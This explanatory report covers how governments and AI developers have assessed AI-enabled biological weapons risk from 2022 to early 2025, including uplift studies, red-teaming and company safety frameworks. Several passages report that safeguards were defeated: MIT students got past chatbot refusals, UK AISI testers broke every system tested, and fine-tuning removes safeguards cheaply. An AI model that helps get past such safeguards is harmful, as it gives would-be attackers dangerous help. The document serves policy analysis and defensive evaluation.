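# Government assessments of AI-enabled biological misuse risk and their effect on developer safeguards

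## How AI could help make a biological weapon, and who assesses the risk

A biological weapon is a pathogen or toxin used deliberately to cause harm. Making one has always taken specialist knowledge, and AI systems now answer many specialist questions well. Since 2023, governments have been trying to find out whether access to AI raises the chance that someone carries out a biological attack, by how much, and for which actors. An angry amateur and a state laboratory lack very different things, so the same AI system could help one a lot and the other hardly at all.

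### What stands in an attacker's way

A weapons effort broadly has four stages: planning it, obtaining the material, producing the weapon and using it. Lack of information hinders people most at the planning stage, which largely involves reading and making choices. Knowing what material is needed is not enough to obtain it. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program regulates certain dangerous agents and toxins, and violations carry legal penalties. Many companies that sell made-to-order DNA and RNA also check the order and the customer, a practice known as synthesis screening. Producing a weapon takes equipment, money and hands-on experience. Using one also takes practical skill, and a person who reaches that stage can still fail.

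Turning an AI-generated design into a weapon takes laboratory work. Someone has to synthesise and test the design before anyone knows whether it works, as the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026). A small laboratory pilot study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also describes a large gap between getting an AI system to describe a dangerous design and carrying it out, especially for people without expertise. Part of the gap is a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to convey in writing. How much this holds beginners back is disputed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026), Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders concluded that wrong advice from the AI models was also a barrier in one 2025 trial.

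Two kinds of AI are relevant to this risk, general chatbots and biological AI tools. A general chatbot runs on a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of text. It can explain a field, help with a plan and suggest why an experiment went wrong. A biological AI tool is a specialised model trained on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. Scientists use these tools to predict protein structures or design new molecules, as the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains in *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026).

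More than 50 experts from universities, industry and government discussed both chatbots and biological tools at a Washington roundtable in June 2025. The summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) gives the now usual view that chatbots may make misuse easier for a wider range of people, while biological tools may extend what sophisticated actors can do. These roles overlap, because chatbots increasingly work as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with other software. An agent could operate a biological tool for someone unable to run it alone. Participants wanted evaluators to assess such combinations instead of one model at a time.

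Which sort of AI matters more depends on whether the attacker is a novice, a trained individual, an expert group or a state. A novice has little or no laboratory training (each study sets its own limit) and lacks nearly everything needed, so good information could help a great deal with planning but still leave the person unable to produce the weapon. A trained individual, such as someone with a biology degree and a few years of laboratory work, already has some of the tacit knowledge but lacks colleagues, and a chatbot that can troubleshoot experiments might partly replace them. An expert group has several specialists and its own equipment, so textbook information would add little, but a biological AI tool might save the group time or make a harder project feasible. A state has laboratories, staff and money, and doesn't have to evade the police. AI may speed up its work too, but the restrictions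 on a commercial chatbot are unlikely to delay it for long, since it could run its own model.

A threat model is an explicit account of who might attack, with what resources, by what route, and what now stops them. Two officials can accept the same test results and still disagree about the danger if one is picturing a novice and the other a trained virologist.

None of the four kinds covers people who mean no harm. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published by the policy institute GovAI in August 2026, observes that assessments have largely dealt with deliberate misuse. It argues for more attention to accidents, particularly among "gray zone" actors, such as hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories, whose numbers AI may increase. This criticism seems fair, and it means that even a complete assessment of attackers would leave out some of the biological risk from AI.

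### Uplift, and how it differs from risk

The standard measure of AI's contribution is uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than similar people do with only ordinary resources such as the internet. If a novice completes a task with a chatbot's help, that isn't evidence of uplift until the result is compared with how novices do with a search engine. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testers, also defines human uplift studies by comparison with a "status quo". The Congressional Research Service uses the word more loosely, for any increase in a person's knowledge or skills.

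In a hypothetical example, 2% of people succeed at a task without AI and 5% succeed with it. The relative uplift is 5 ÷ 2 = 2.5, and the absolute uplift is 5 − 2 = 3 percentage points. Someone could alarm people by reporting that AI makes success two and a half times as likely, or calm them by reporting that 95% still fail. Both statements are accurate, so a relative figure is close to useless without its baseline.

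Studies often report a third number, the odds ratio, which readers easily mistake for relative uplift. Odds are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, non-experts used leading AI models to write a protocol (a step-by-step laboratory plan) for a virology procedure. Their odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times those of a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

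When success is rare, the odds ratio is close to the relative uplift; in the invented example above, the odds ratio is about 2.6. When success is common, the odds ratio can be much larger than the relative uplift. If 30% of an internet-only group succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 67% succeeded with AI, a relative uplift of only 2.2 but an absolute uplift of 37 points. The task in UK AISI's study was to write the plan, which is much easier than carrying it out.

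Low success rates are also hard to measure. A trial would need roughly 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 2% and 5%, at the conventional 5% significance level. That is a lot of people for a laboratory trial, and a smaller one that finds "no significant difference" may have been too small to detect it.

Official guidance on all this is still in draft. On 24 November 2026 the US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced a first public draft on how to evaluate uplift, in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the term the US government now prefers to "AI".)

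Even a perfect measurement of uplift would not be a measurement of risk. For any one kind of actor, the expected harm is roughly

number of people who try × chance that each succeeds × harm done by a success

and the total is the sum over all kinds of actor. Uplift concerns only the middle term. Ten novices with a 2% chance each give 0.2 expected successes, and with a 5% chance they give 0.5. If AI also encouraged ten more people to try, the figure would be 1.0, five times the starting point, although the uplift per person had not changed.

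The example can be extended with one expert group, whose chance of success AI raises from 40% to 44%, a relative uplift of only 1.1. If a novice's success does one unit of harm and the expert group's does a hundred, AI adds 0.3 units of expected harm through the ten novices and 4 units through the experts. If every success did the same harm, the novices would matter more, at 0.3 units against 0.04. These values are made up, and the real ones for the first and third terms are mostly guesswork. Much of the disagreement about AI and biological weapons is probably about those two terms, even when people argue about test scores.

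The effect of AI assistance is similarly hard to judge because an attack has to succeed at several stages. Suppose an AI system raises the chance of making a workable plan from 50% to 100% and changes nothing else. If only one workable plan in a hundred succeeds at the later stages, the overall chance of a successful attack doubles from 0.5% to 1%.

### Safeguards and the official testers

An AI developer can try to lower the middle term with safeguards, which are measures that make its model less useful to an attacker. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type and what the model produces, monitor accounts for suspicious patterns, and reserve some sensitive abilities for vetted users. They also protect the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, because a thief who had them could run the model without the other protections. Anyone can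 download and run an open-weight model, and alter it to remove its safeguards. Some developers have promised stronger safeguards once a model reaches a level of ability they defined in advance, called a capability threshold. The mix of safeguards varies by company, and in the United States companies still largely make these choices themselves, because Congress had passed no law giving federal agencies broad authority over AI by November 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

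Model safeguards are only one place to intervene. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, make separate recommendations on general-purpose models, biological data, biological AI tools and DNA synthesis. The experts at the 2025 roundtable judged model safeguards necessary but insufficient, the Federation of American Scientists reported, and several considered synthesis screening an especially practical addition. Restricting a biological tool to vetted users achieves less if a coding agent can rebuild it from the limited information its makers publish. UK AISI has begun testing whether agents can do this.

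Two government bodies appear often in the history of these assessments. One is UK AISI, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In its first two years it studied more than 30 leading AI systems. Its chemistry and biology team shares findings directly with AI companies, British officials and allied governments.

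The American counterpart is part of NIST. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "SI", as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. By that November the center was calling itself the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most of its published work uses the name CAISI.

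According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that may threaten national security, including biosecurity. It also runs a taskforce on national-security testing that had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. Two of its other jobs fit slightly awkwardly with testing. It is industry's main point of contact in the government, and it represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". Its place in the government may be changing. In *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), Reuters relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials.

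### Five kinds of assessment

Governments have drawn on five kinds of assessment, which bear on different parts of the calculation above.

1. An intelligence judgement rests on what security agencies know about people and groups. On 13 October 2026, for example, Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, warned that AI could change the biological weapons threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). Judgements like this are nearly the only evidence on how many people are trying and what they want. Outsiders can seldom check them, because the agencies keep their sources secret, and knowing a group's intentions does not reveal what a model could do for it.

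2. An expert report brings together published studies and specialists' opinions. It can consider all four stages at once and set out rival threat models, which no single experiment does. It adds no new measurements, and it ages fast. One participant at the 2025 roundtable complained that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and used models from 2022, as the Federation of American Scientists recorded.

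3. A test of a model's ability measures what the model, or a person using it, can do. UK AISI uses sets of questions, longer tasks such as writing protocols, tasks for agents, and human uplift studies. Some of this is pre-deployment testing, which happens before a model's release, and testers may receive a safeguards-off version, a copy with some or all safeguards disabled, so that refusals do not hide what the model knows. Such tests are good at showing change over time. On UK AISI's open-ended biology questions, where human experts scored 38%, models first overtook the experts in early 2024. Yet UK AISI itself cautions that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher gives. An uplift study gets closer to the real question, but its participants are volunteers with no wish to hurt anyone, and it usually covers one stage of the work.

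4. A test of safeguards asks how hard it is to get forbidden help out of a model. It relies on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail or act as an adversary would. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to defeat the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request, and it found weaknesses in every system it tested. A successful break proves that a weakness exists. A failed attempt proves much less, since other people with more time might manage it. Comparing developers is difficult as well, because the field had no agreed way to evaluate these safeguards as of June 2026, according to GovAI.

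5. A review of foreign models looks at systems from developers outside the assessing government's reach. In 2026 CAISI assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, both open-weight models from Chinese companies. A review of this kind can tell officials what is available to someone whom an American company has refused or banned. It usually comes after release, and by then people have copies on their own computers, which neither the developer nor any government can recall.

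## 2022 to 2023: First warnings, company pledges and official risk papers

Concern about AI and biological weapons grew out of older worries about biotechnology. In 2022 Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published a paper subtitled "Preparing for a future in which thousands can release new pandemics". The same year a small American company warned about chemical weapons, reporting that its specialised drug-discovery software could propose thousands of toxic molecules within hours. Attention turned to chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By March 2023 Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, was raising similar concerns in Senate testimony, but the first widely discussed evidence on chatbots came from a classroom.

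### The exercise at MIT

Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, gave non-scientist students one hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Esvelt conceived the study. Students and instructors split into three groups of three or four, and no one with graduate-level training in science took part. Each group shared one computer with access to GPT-4 (limited to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several other chatbots.

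Within the hour, the chatbots had named four potential pandemic pathogens, outlined how scientists produce such agents and suggested where someone might find materials and help. Two groups were occasionally refused but got past the refusals, and the third was never refused. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified".

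The exercise can't support a conclusion that strong. It had no control group of students who tried the same task with only a search engine, so nobody can calculate uplift from it. Participants could also search the web on their own devices, which makes it hard to tell what the chatbots contributed. They had heard experts lecture on biological risk beforehand, so they probably knew better than most people what to ask. Nobody obtained or made anything, so the exercise left out the stages where tacit knowledge matters most.

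Soice and colleagues admitted much of this. They called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" and said that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic. They also judged that none of the four pathogens was an especially likely source of a deliberate pandemic. One would certainly cause a pandemic if released, but non-scientists could not make it, and the chatbots had overlooked one of the difficulties. The more accessible pathogens were unlikely to cause a pandemic even if released deliberately.

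Soice and colleagues said the chatbots fell short mainly because of limited public knowledge about which agents could cause a pandemic, and only secondarily because of the chatbots' own limits. If they were right, a single published discovery could make existing chatbots much more dangerous. A sceptic would reply that most beginners would still fail at the laboratory work. Soice and colleagues answered that someone without the skills might turn to others for that work. An hour of questions to a chatbot can't show whether this would succeed, because that depends on how carefully laboratories check their customers.

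They recommended that outside experts evaluate every new language model larger than GPT-3 before its release, that developers remove the most dangerous papers from training data, and that all DNA suppliers screen orders. They estimated that removing under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. Esvelt was also affiliated with the SecureDNA Foundation, which works on screening DNA synthesis orders, one of the measures they recommended.

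Later researchers tried to measure what the MIT class could not, for example in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). UK AISI's study of virology protocols, described above, included the internet-only group that the MIT exercise lacked.

### Anthropic's testimony to the Senate

The warning that most alarmed politicians came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. Some steps in causing biological harm depend on knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, described a six-month study in which Anthropic worked with biosecurity experts to find out whether AI could supply that knowledge. He reported that AI systems could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably".

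Amodei's forecast was much bolder. He told the senators that extrapolating to the systems expected in two to three years (mid-2025 to mid-2026) suggested "a substantial risk" that AI could fill in all the missing pieces if nobody put suitable safeguards in place. That would give many more people the technical ability to carry out a large-scale attack.

The published basis for the forecast was a trend in computing. Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these give

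low estimate: 2 × 1.4 × 2 ≈ 6 times a year

high estimate: 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 times a year

or somewhere between about 30 and 400 times over two years. That's an enormous increase, but the forecast needs a second step, from computing power to the ability to answer the hard biological questions reliably. The testimony contained no scores or test questions from which a reader could judge that step. Amodei described the findings only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. Secrecy makes sense for a subject like this, but it left outsiders unable to check the claim.

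Anthropic's motives can be read in more than one way. The company was admitting a danger in its own product, and Amodei said it had already trained its models to be less likely to answer harmful biological questions and built systems to detect people who broke its rules. But he was also asking Congress to require safety tests, which a well-funded company could afford more easily than a small rival. The company's motives don't settle whether the six-month study was sound.

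The spoken forecast seems to have left out the condition about safeguards. The version quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* doesn't include it, and goes straight from the missing pieces to "many more actors" carrying out attacks. Senators from both parties expressed alarm, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). Developers did add safeguards in the years that followed, so the written forecast, which included the condition, is difficult to judge right or wrong.

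### The first official judgements

The British government addressed the subject in very general terms in its *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2023), published in June, the same month as the MIT paper. It judged that the merging of bioscience with robotics, machine learning and AI had "paved the way for automated approaches to biology", creating "new cyberbiosecurity risk". It warned more broadly of "new, potentially extreme risks" from advancing science, because more people could do risky research cheaply and someone might misuse DNA synthesis to build new pathogens. The strategy also repeated an earlier assessment that a terrorist group was likely to launch a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attack by 2030, but that assessment covers all four kinds of weapon together and isn't an estimate of what AI would add.

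The strategy also presented AI as a benefit. One case study praised AlphaFold, a system from the London company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins, and noted that DeepMind had consulted more than 30 experts, including biosecurity specialists, before making it freely available. Ministers said only that future prevention measures "could include" incentives for screening DNA orders and customers. The strategy still provides the framework for British policy, according to the *UK Biological Security Strategy Implementation Report* for the year to July 2026.

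The first step in the United States was a set of voluntary commitments from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The White House announced them on 21 July 2023, four days before Amodei testified, as PBS reported in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*. The companies agreed to internal and external red-teaming of their major new models. The White House's text of the commitments, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), committed them to give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways in which AI can "lower barriers to entry" for developing or using weapons. It did not estimate how large these risks were.

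The red-teaming pledge had two large gaps. First, it applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4 and every other model already released, so it did not cover the chatbots that the MIT students had just questioned. Second, as GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* pointed out, the commitments did not explain how red-teaming would inform decisions about release. On a strict reading, a company could discover a serious danger, disclose it, release the model anyway and still have kept this pledge.

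Eight more companies joined the voluntary commitments on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The September version of the commitments, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), asked companies to consider biological risks "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This qualifier is sensible for a company whose product only makes pictures, though it seems to let the company decide what is relevant.

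Britain returned to the subject in late October, publishing several papers days before it hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. *Safety and Security Risks of Generative Artificial Intelligence to 2025* judged that the technology was more likely to amplify existing risks than to create wholly new ones. It said that violent groups could use generative AI to gather knowledge for chemical, biological and radiological attacks, and that the safeguards companies were building varied in effectiveness. Attackers would still need equipment and tacit knowledge, but these barriers had been falling and AI might speed up the fall. A companion discussion paper, *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, acknowledged that experts disagreed about the size of the risk. Of the official statements in 2023, these two papers came closest to a threat model, because they considered who might attack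 and what would still stop them.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) makes one direct judgement on biology, that AI could "substantially" increase the risk that someone misuses synthetic DNA or RNA. Mostly, though, it told officials to investigate, and it started three pieces of work.

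- The Secretary of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop CBRN weapons, with "a particular focus on biological weapons", and to report to the president with recommendations for overseeing AI models.
- The Secretary of Defense had 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies, which advise the government on science. It was to cover how AI could raise or reduce biological risk, including through models trained on biological data, and what risks came with using government-held data on pathogens to train AI.
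- The Secretary of Energy had 270 days to produce a plan for tools that could test whether models generate dangerous biological, chemical or nuclear information.

The first two led to reports in 2024 and 2025.

The order also created a reporting duty under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to require developers of "dual-use foundation models" to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of model weights and the results of their red-teaming. Until NIST had written testing guidance, companies had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. Amodei had asked Congress to make companies pass tests before releasing a model, but the order required them only to disclose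 results.

A model could meet the definition by "substantially lowering the barrier of entry" for non-experts to make or use CBRN weapons, even if its developer had added safeguards. In a commentary, Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington policy institute, explained that the reason for including safeguarded models was that people can easily train the safeguards away, sometimes for a few hundred dollars (CNAS, 2023).

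Since nobody could say in advance which models would prove dangerous, the order used computing power as a stand-in. Until officials defined something better, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also made companies report any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, which gives a sense of scale. Running at its theoretical maximum, the smallest such cluster would need

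10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000,000 seconds, or about 12 days, for the general threshold

10²³ ÷ 10²⁰ = 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, for the biological one

The lower threshold was meant to cover biological AI tools, many of which the general definition would have missed because it required broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters. These tools were a concern because someone could exploit them to design new pathogens or toxins, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University explained in *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*. Computing power is useful to regulators because it is easy to estimate before training begins, but it is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on unusually sensitive data could fall below the threshold, and a large, harmless one could exceed it.

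The order used the government's power as a funder to promote synthesis screening. The White House science office had 180 days to set up a framework encouraging suppliers to screen. Agencies that fund life-science research then had another 180 days to require the researchers they funded to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework. Homeland Security was to test how well the screening worked. The order did not oblige a supplier to screen if its customers had no federal money, and an attacker would more likely resemble those customers.

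President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. This removed the basis for the reporting duty, but the studies already under way outlasted the order because their reports remained available.

### The first company frameworks

On 19 September, before Biden signed the order, Anthropic (2023) issued version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which sorts models into AI Safety Levels modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. The policy placed Claude 2 and similar models at level 2, where a model might give information about biological weapons that a search engine could not, but too unreliably to be useful. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, compared with search engines and textbooks. Anthropic defined catastrophe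 as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Anthropic promised to protect level 3 models well enough that criminals and terrorists would be unlikely to steal their weights. It would not release such a model until leading experts had spent at least dozens of hours per subject trying and failing to get seriously dangerous help from it. The company would automatically monitor for misuse and keep records of inputs and outputs for at least 30 days. If its safety measures were not ready, it would pause training or delay release. To avoid crossing the threshold by accident, it would test models during training after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms.

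These were serious promises, but Anthropic had not yet defined the biological threshold they depended on, so the company had to judge for itself what "substantially" meant. The policy listed five sample tasks and set a pass mark of 50% for the other route to level 3, a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, but it gave no number for biological misuse. Anthropic said it would work out threat models and tests with experts, and acknowledged "disagreements about threat models".

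OpenAI followed on 18 December with a more detailed scale. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives each model one score without safeguards and another with them. The second score determines whether OpenAI may release the model.

| CBRN level | What the model can do | Consequence if the model is still at this level with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Offer information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | OpenAI may release it |
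| Medium | Give experts meaningfully better help with creating a known threat | OpenAI may release it |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new threat, or someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a threat | OpenAI may develop it further but not release it |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, enable anyone to create a known one, or do the whole job without human help when connected to equipment | OpenAI may not develop it further, except to make it safer |

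The debatable level is medium, which allowed OpenAI to release a model that gave real help to experts, on the grounds that experts already have the knowledge and have reputations to lose. That is reasonable if the main worry is a large number of novices, but less reassuring if a few experts account for most of the expected harm, as in the invented example in the previous section. OpenAI called its thresholds "speculative" and expected to revise them. Its head of preparedness, Aleksander Madry, told Axios, "We really need to have science" (*OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk*, 2023).

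Both companies have since rewritten these documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and a later edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

### Who informed whom

Neither of the first frameworks cites a government finding about AI and biology. Anthropic based its view of Claude 2 on its own red-teaming. OpenAI said its framework distilled its own practical experience. Governments could hardly have supplied the evidence, since they had only begun to set up their own testers, while the companies could test their own models before anyone else.

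Information was flowing from companies to the government. Amodei told the Senate that Anthropic had recently briefed several US government officials and that they had found the results "disquieting". Three months later the executive order instructed Homeland Security to consult private AI laboratories, among others, for its report. Some of the official concern in 2023 may therefore have come from the companies. It could still be correct, but a government statement and a company warning from that year shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence unless they are shown to have had separate sources.

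Governments did influence the companies through policy. Anthropic wrote that its commitments were in the spirit of work by ARC Evals, a non-profit group that tests AI models, and of "emerging government policy proposals" in Britain, the European Union and the United States. It published them a week after the White House said an executive order was coming. OpenAI presented its framework as one way of meeting the July commitments. Government pressure probably helped bring about the written frameworks and influenced their timing. How much it helped can't be judged from the order of events, because Anthropic was studying biological misuse months before the White House announced any pledges.

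The companies and governments had also based a lot of policy on very little measurement. The MIT exercise had no control group, and Anthropic's study was private. OpenAI's framework included a sample scorecard with tests comparing people who had GPT and a search engine with people who had only the search engine, but it showed the placeholder "X%" instead of results.

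## 2024 to early 2025: First studies and reports find little added risk

In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published a study comparing people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet, a comparison the MIT exercise had lacked. Neither was a government study. RAND funded its study from gifts and its own income, and OpenAI tested its own model. Officials had few other measurements of uplift, and American officials later cited RAND's repeatedly.

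### RAND's planning exercise

Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, had teams of three researchers play attackers and write a plan. The four scenarios involved a doomsday cult, a domestic extremist group, a terrorist faction trying to destabilise a region, and a private military company helping another party prepare for war. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot, LLM A for one and LLM B for the other. RAND did not name the two models, which were current in summer 2023. The 12 teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours. RAND suggested that every team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models, so the exercise did not mainly test novices.

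Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, graded the plans. Each plan got one score from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless) for its biology and another for its operations, and the researchers combined them:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

A plan that scores 3 on both gets a viability of 3, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets only about 2.2, although the totals are equal. Mouton and colleagues chose this formula because an attack needs both halves to work.

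Plans from the internet-only teams scored 3.52 on average, and plans from the teams with a chatbot scored 3.30. This difference was not statistically significant. If chatbots had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64), and researchers usually require a figure below 5% to call a result significant. Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 higher than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 lower, but neither difference was significant. No plan reached 7, the lowest "satisfactory" score.

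The chat logs show one possible reason for this. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. LLM B answered more freely, but its users lost time checking its answers. The chatbots' safeguards may therefore explain part of the result, which doesn't show what effect the same models would have had without them.

RAND also ran three extra teams, all with a chatbot. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Two of the extra teams consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. No similar team worked without a chatbot, so the exercise can't show how much the chatbot helped them, if at all. The third extra team was highly skilled with language models and got the top score, 5.24. Mouton and colleagues credited its careful reading of published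 research instead of the chatbot. This plan also had fewer graders, who skipped the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

### What 12 teams can't rule out

"No significant difference" sounds a lot like "no difference", but with so few teams the two are far apart. RAND published every team's score, so the uncertainty is easy to work out. The variance (a measure of how spread out the scores are) was about 0.34 for the four internet-only teams and 0.99 for the eight main teams with a chatbot. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which chance would shift the gap between the two averages, is

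√(0.34 ÷ 4 + 0.99 ÷ 8) ≈ 0.46 points

For a sample this small, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.25 standard errors either side of the measured gap:

−0.22 ± 1.03, or roughly −1.25 to +0.8 points

The scores are therefore compatible with chatbots making plans about a third worse, and also with chatbots making them nearly a quarter better.

Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point, which is roughly the smallest measured gap that would have counted as significant. But a measured gap can easily be larger or smaller than the true one, so if chatbots improved plans by 1.0 point, an exercise of this size would miss it about half the time. The true improvement would have to be about 1.4 points, or 40% of the internet-only average, to have an 80% chance of being detected. An exercise of this size would detect a true improvement of half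 a point only about one time in six.

The exercise still provides decent evidence that the chatbots of 2023 didn't turn these teams into competent planners. Even if the chatbots had added 0.8 points, the average plan would have scored about 4.3, and RAND describes a 4 as a plan with "multiple flaws". The evidence that the chatbots gave no help is weak.

RAND described its results more cautiously in the report than in the announcement. The report acknowledges that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted the announcement as concluding that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement, since the teams had only written plans.

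### OpenAI's test of 100 people

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger experiment with much shorter tasks. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Everyone worked alone on five written research tasks in a supervised session of up to five hours. Each task covered one stage in the process, from the first idea to the release of a weapon. The tasks involved different agents so that no participant would have a complete plan for any one agent. Graders who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers out of 10.

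Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For the students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift".

The experts' larger gain could come from their knowledge, from the model they used, or from both. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time struggling with its refusals. If the difference in models was the reason, the students' results understate what a beginner could get from a model without safeguards. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

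None of the differences was statistically significant, but this depended on how OpenAI counted. Someone who runs many tests at the 5% level will get some false alarms by luck. OpenAI had five measures, five tasks and two groups, which makes 50 comparisons, and with 50 comparisons one would expect two or three false alarms even if GPT-4 did nothing. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide the threshold by the number of tests:

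0.05 ÷ 50 = 0.001

OpenAI applied this kind of correction and found no statistically significant differences. It acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure, because a single comparison needs no correction.

The correction is sound statistical practice, and a company that left it out would deserve criticism for searching its data for a significant result. But it reduces false alarms by making real effects easier to miss, and OpenAI itself pointed out that missing a danger could do far more harm than a false alarm. With 25 people in each arm, the experiment could detect only very large effects even without the correction. GPT-4 probably did help the experts somewhat with the written tasks.

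Nobody knew how much help would be too much. OpenAI chose a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of concern and found that more people reached it with GPT-4 on almost every task, though again not significantly more. It could not say what increase would be dangerous and asked for research on the subject. Six weeks earlier, the company had published a framework that relied on such judgements.

OpenAI also learned that dangerous information was easier to find online than it had expected. Since biological attacks are still rare, it inferred that getting laboratory access and expertise is probably harder than finding information. That's plausible, but attacks could also be rare because very few people want to carry one out, which would make their rarity weaker evidence that the work is hard.

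Both experiments measured planning and research on paper, with no laboratory work, so neither could measure the effect of tacit knowledge or of an AI system that helps when an experiment goes wrong. They also were not fully independent of each other, because the consultancy Gryphon Scientific designed and graded OpenAI's tasks and supplied 18 of RAND's 45 role-players and two of its eight graders.

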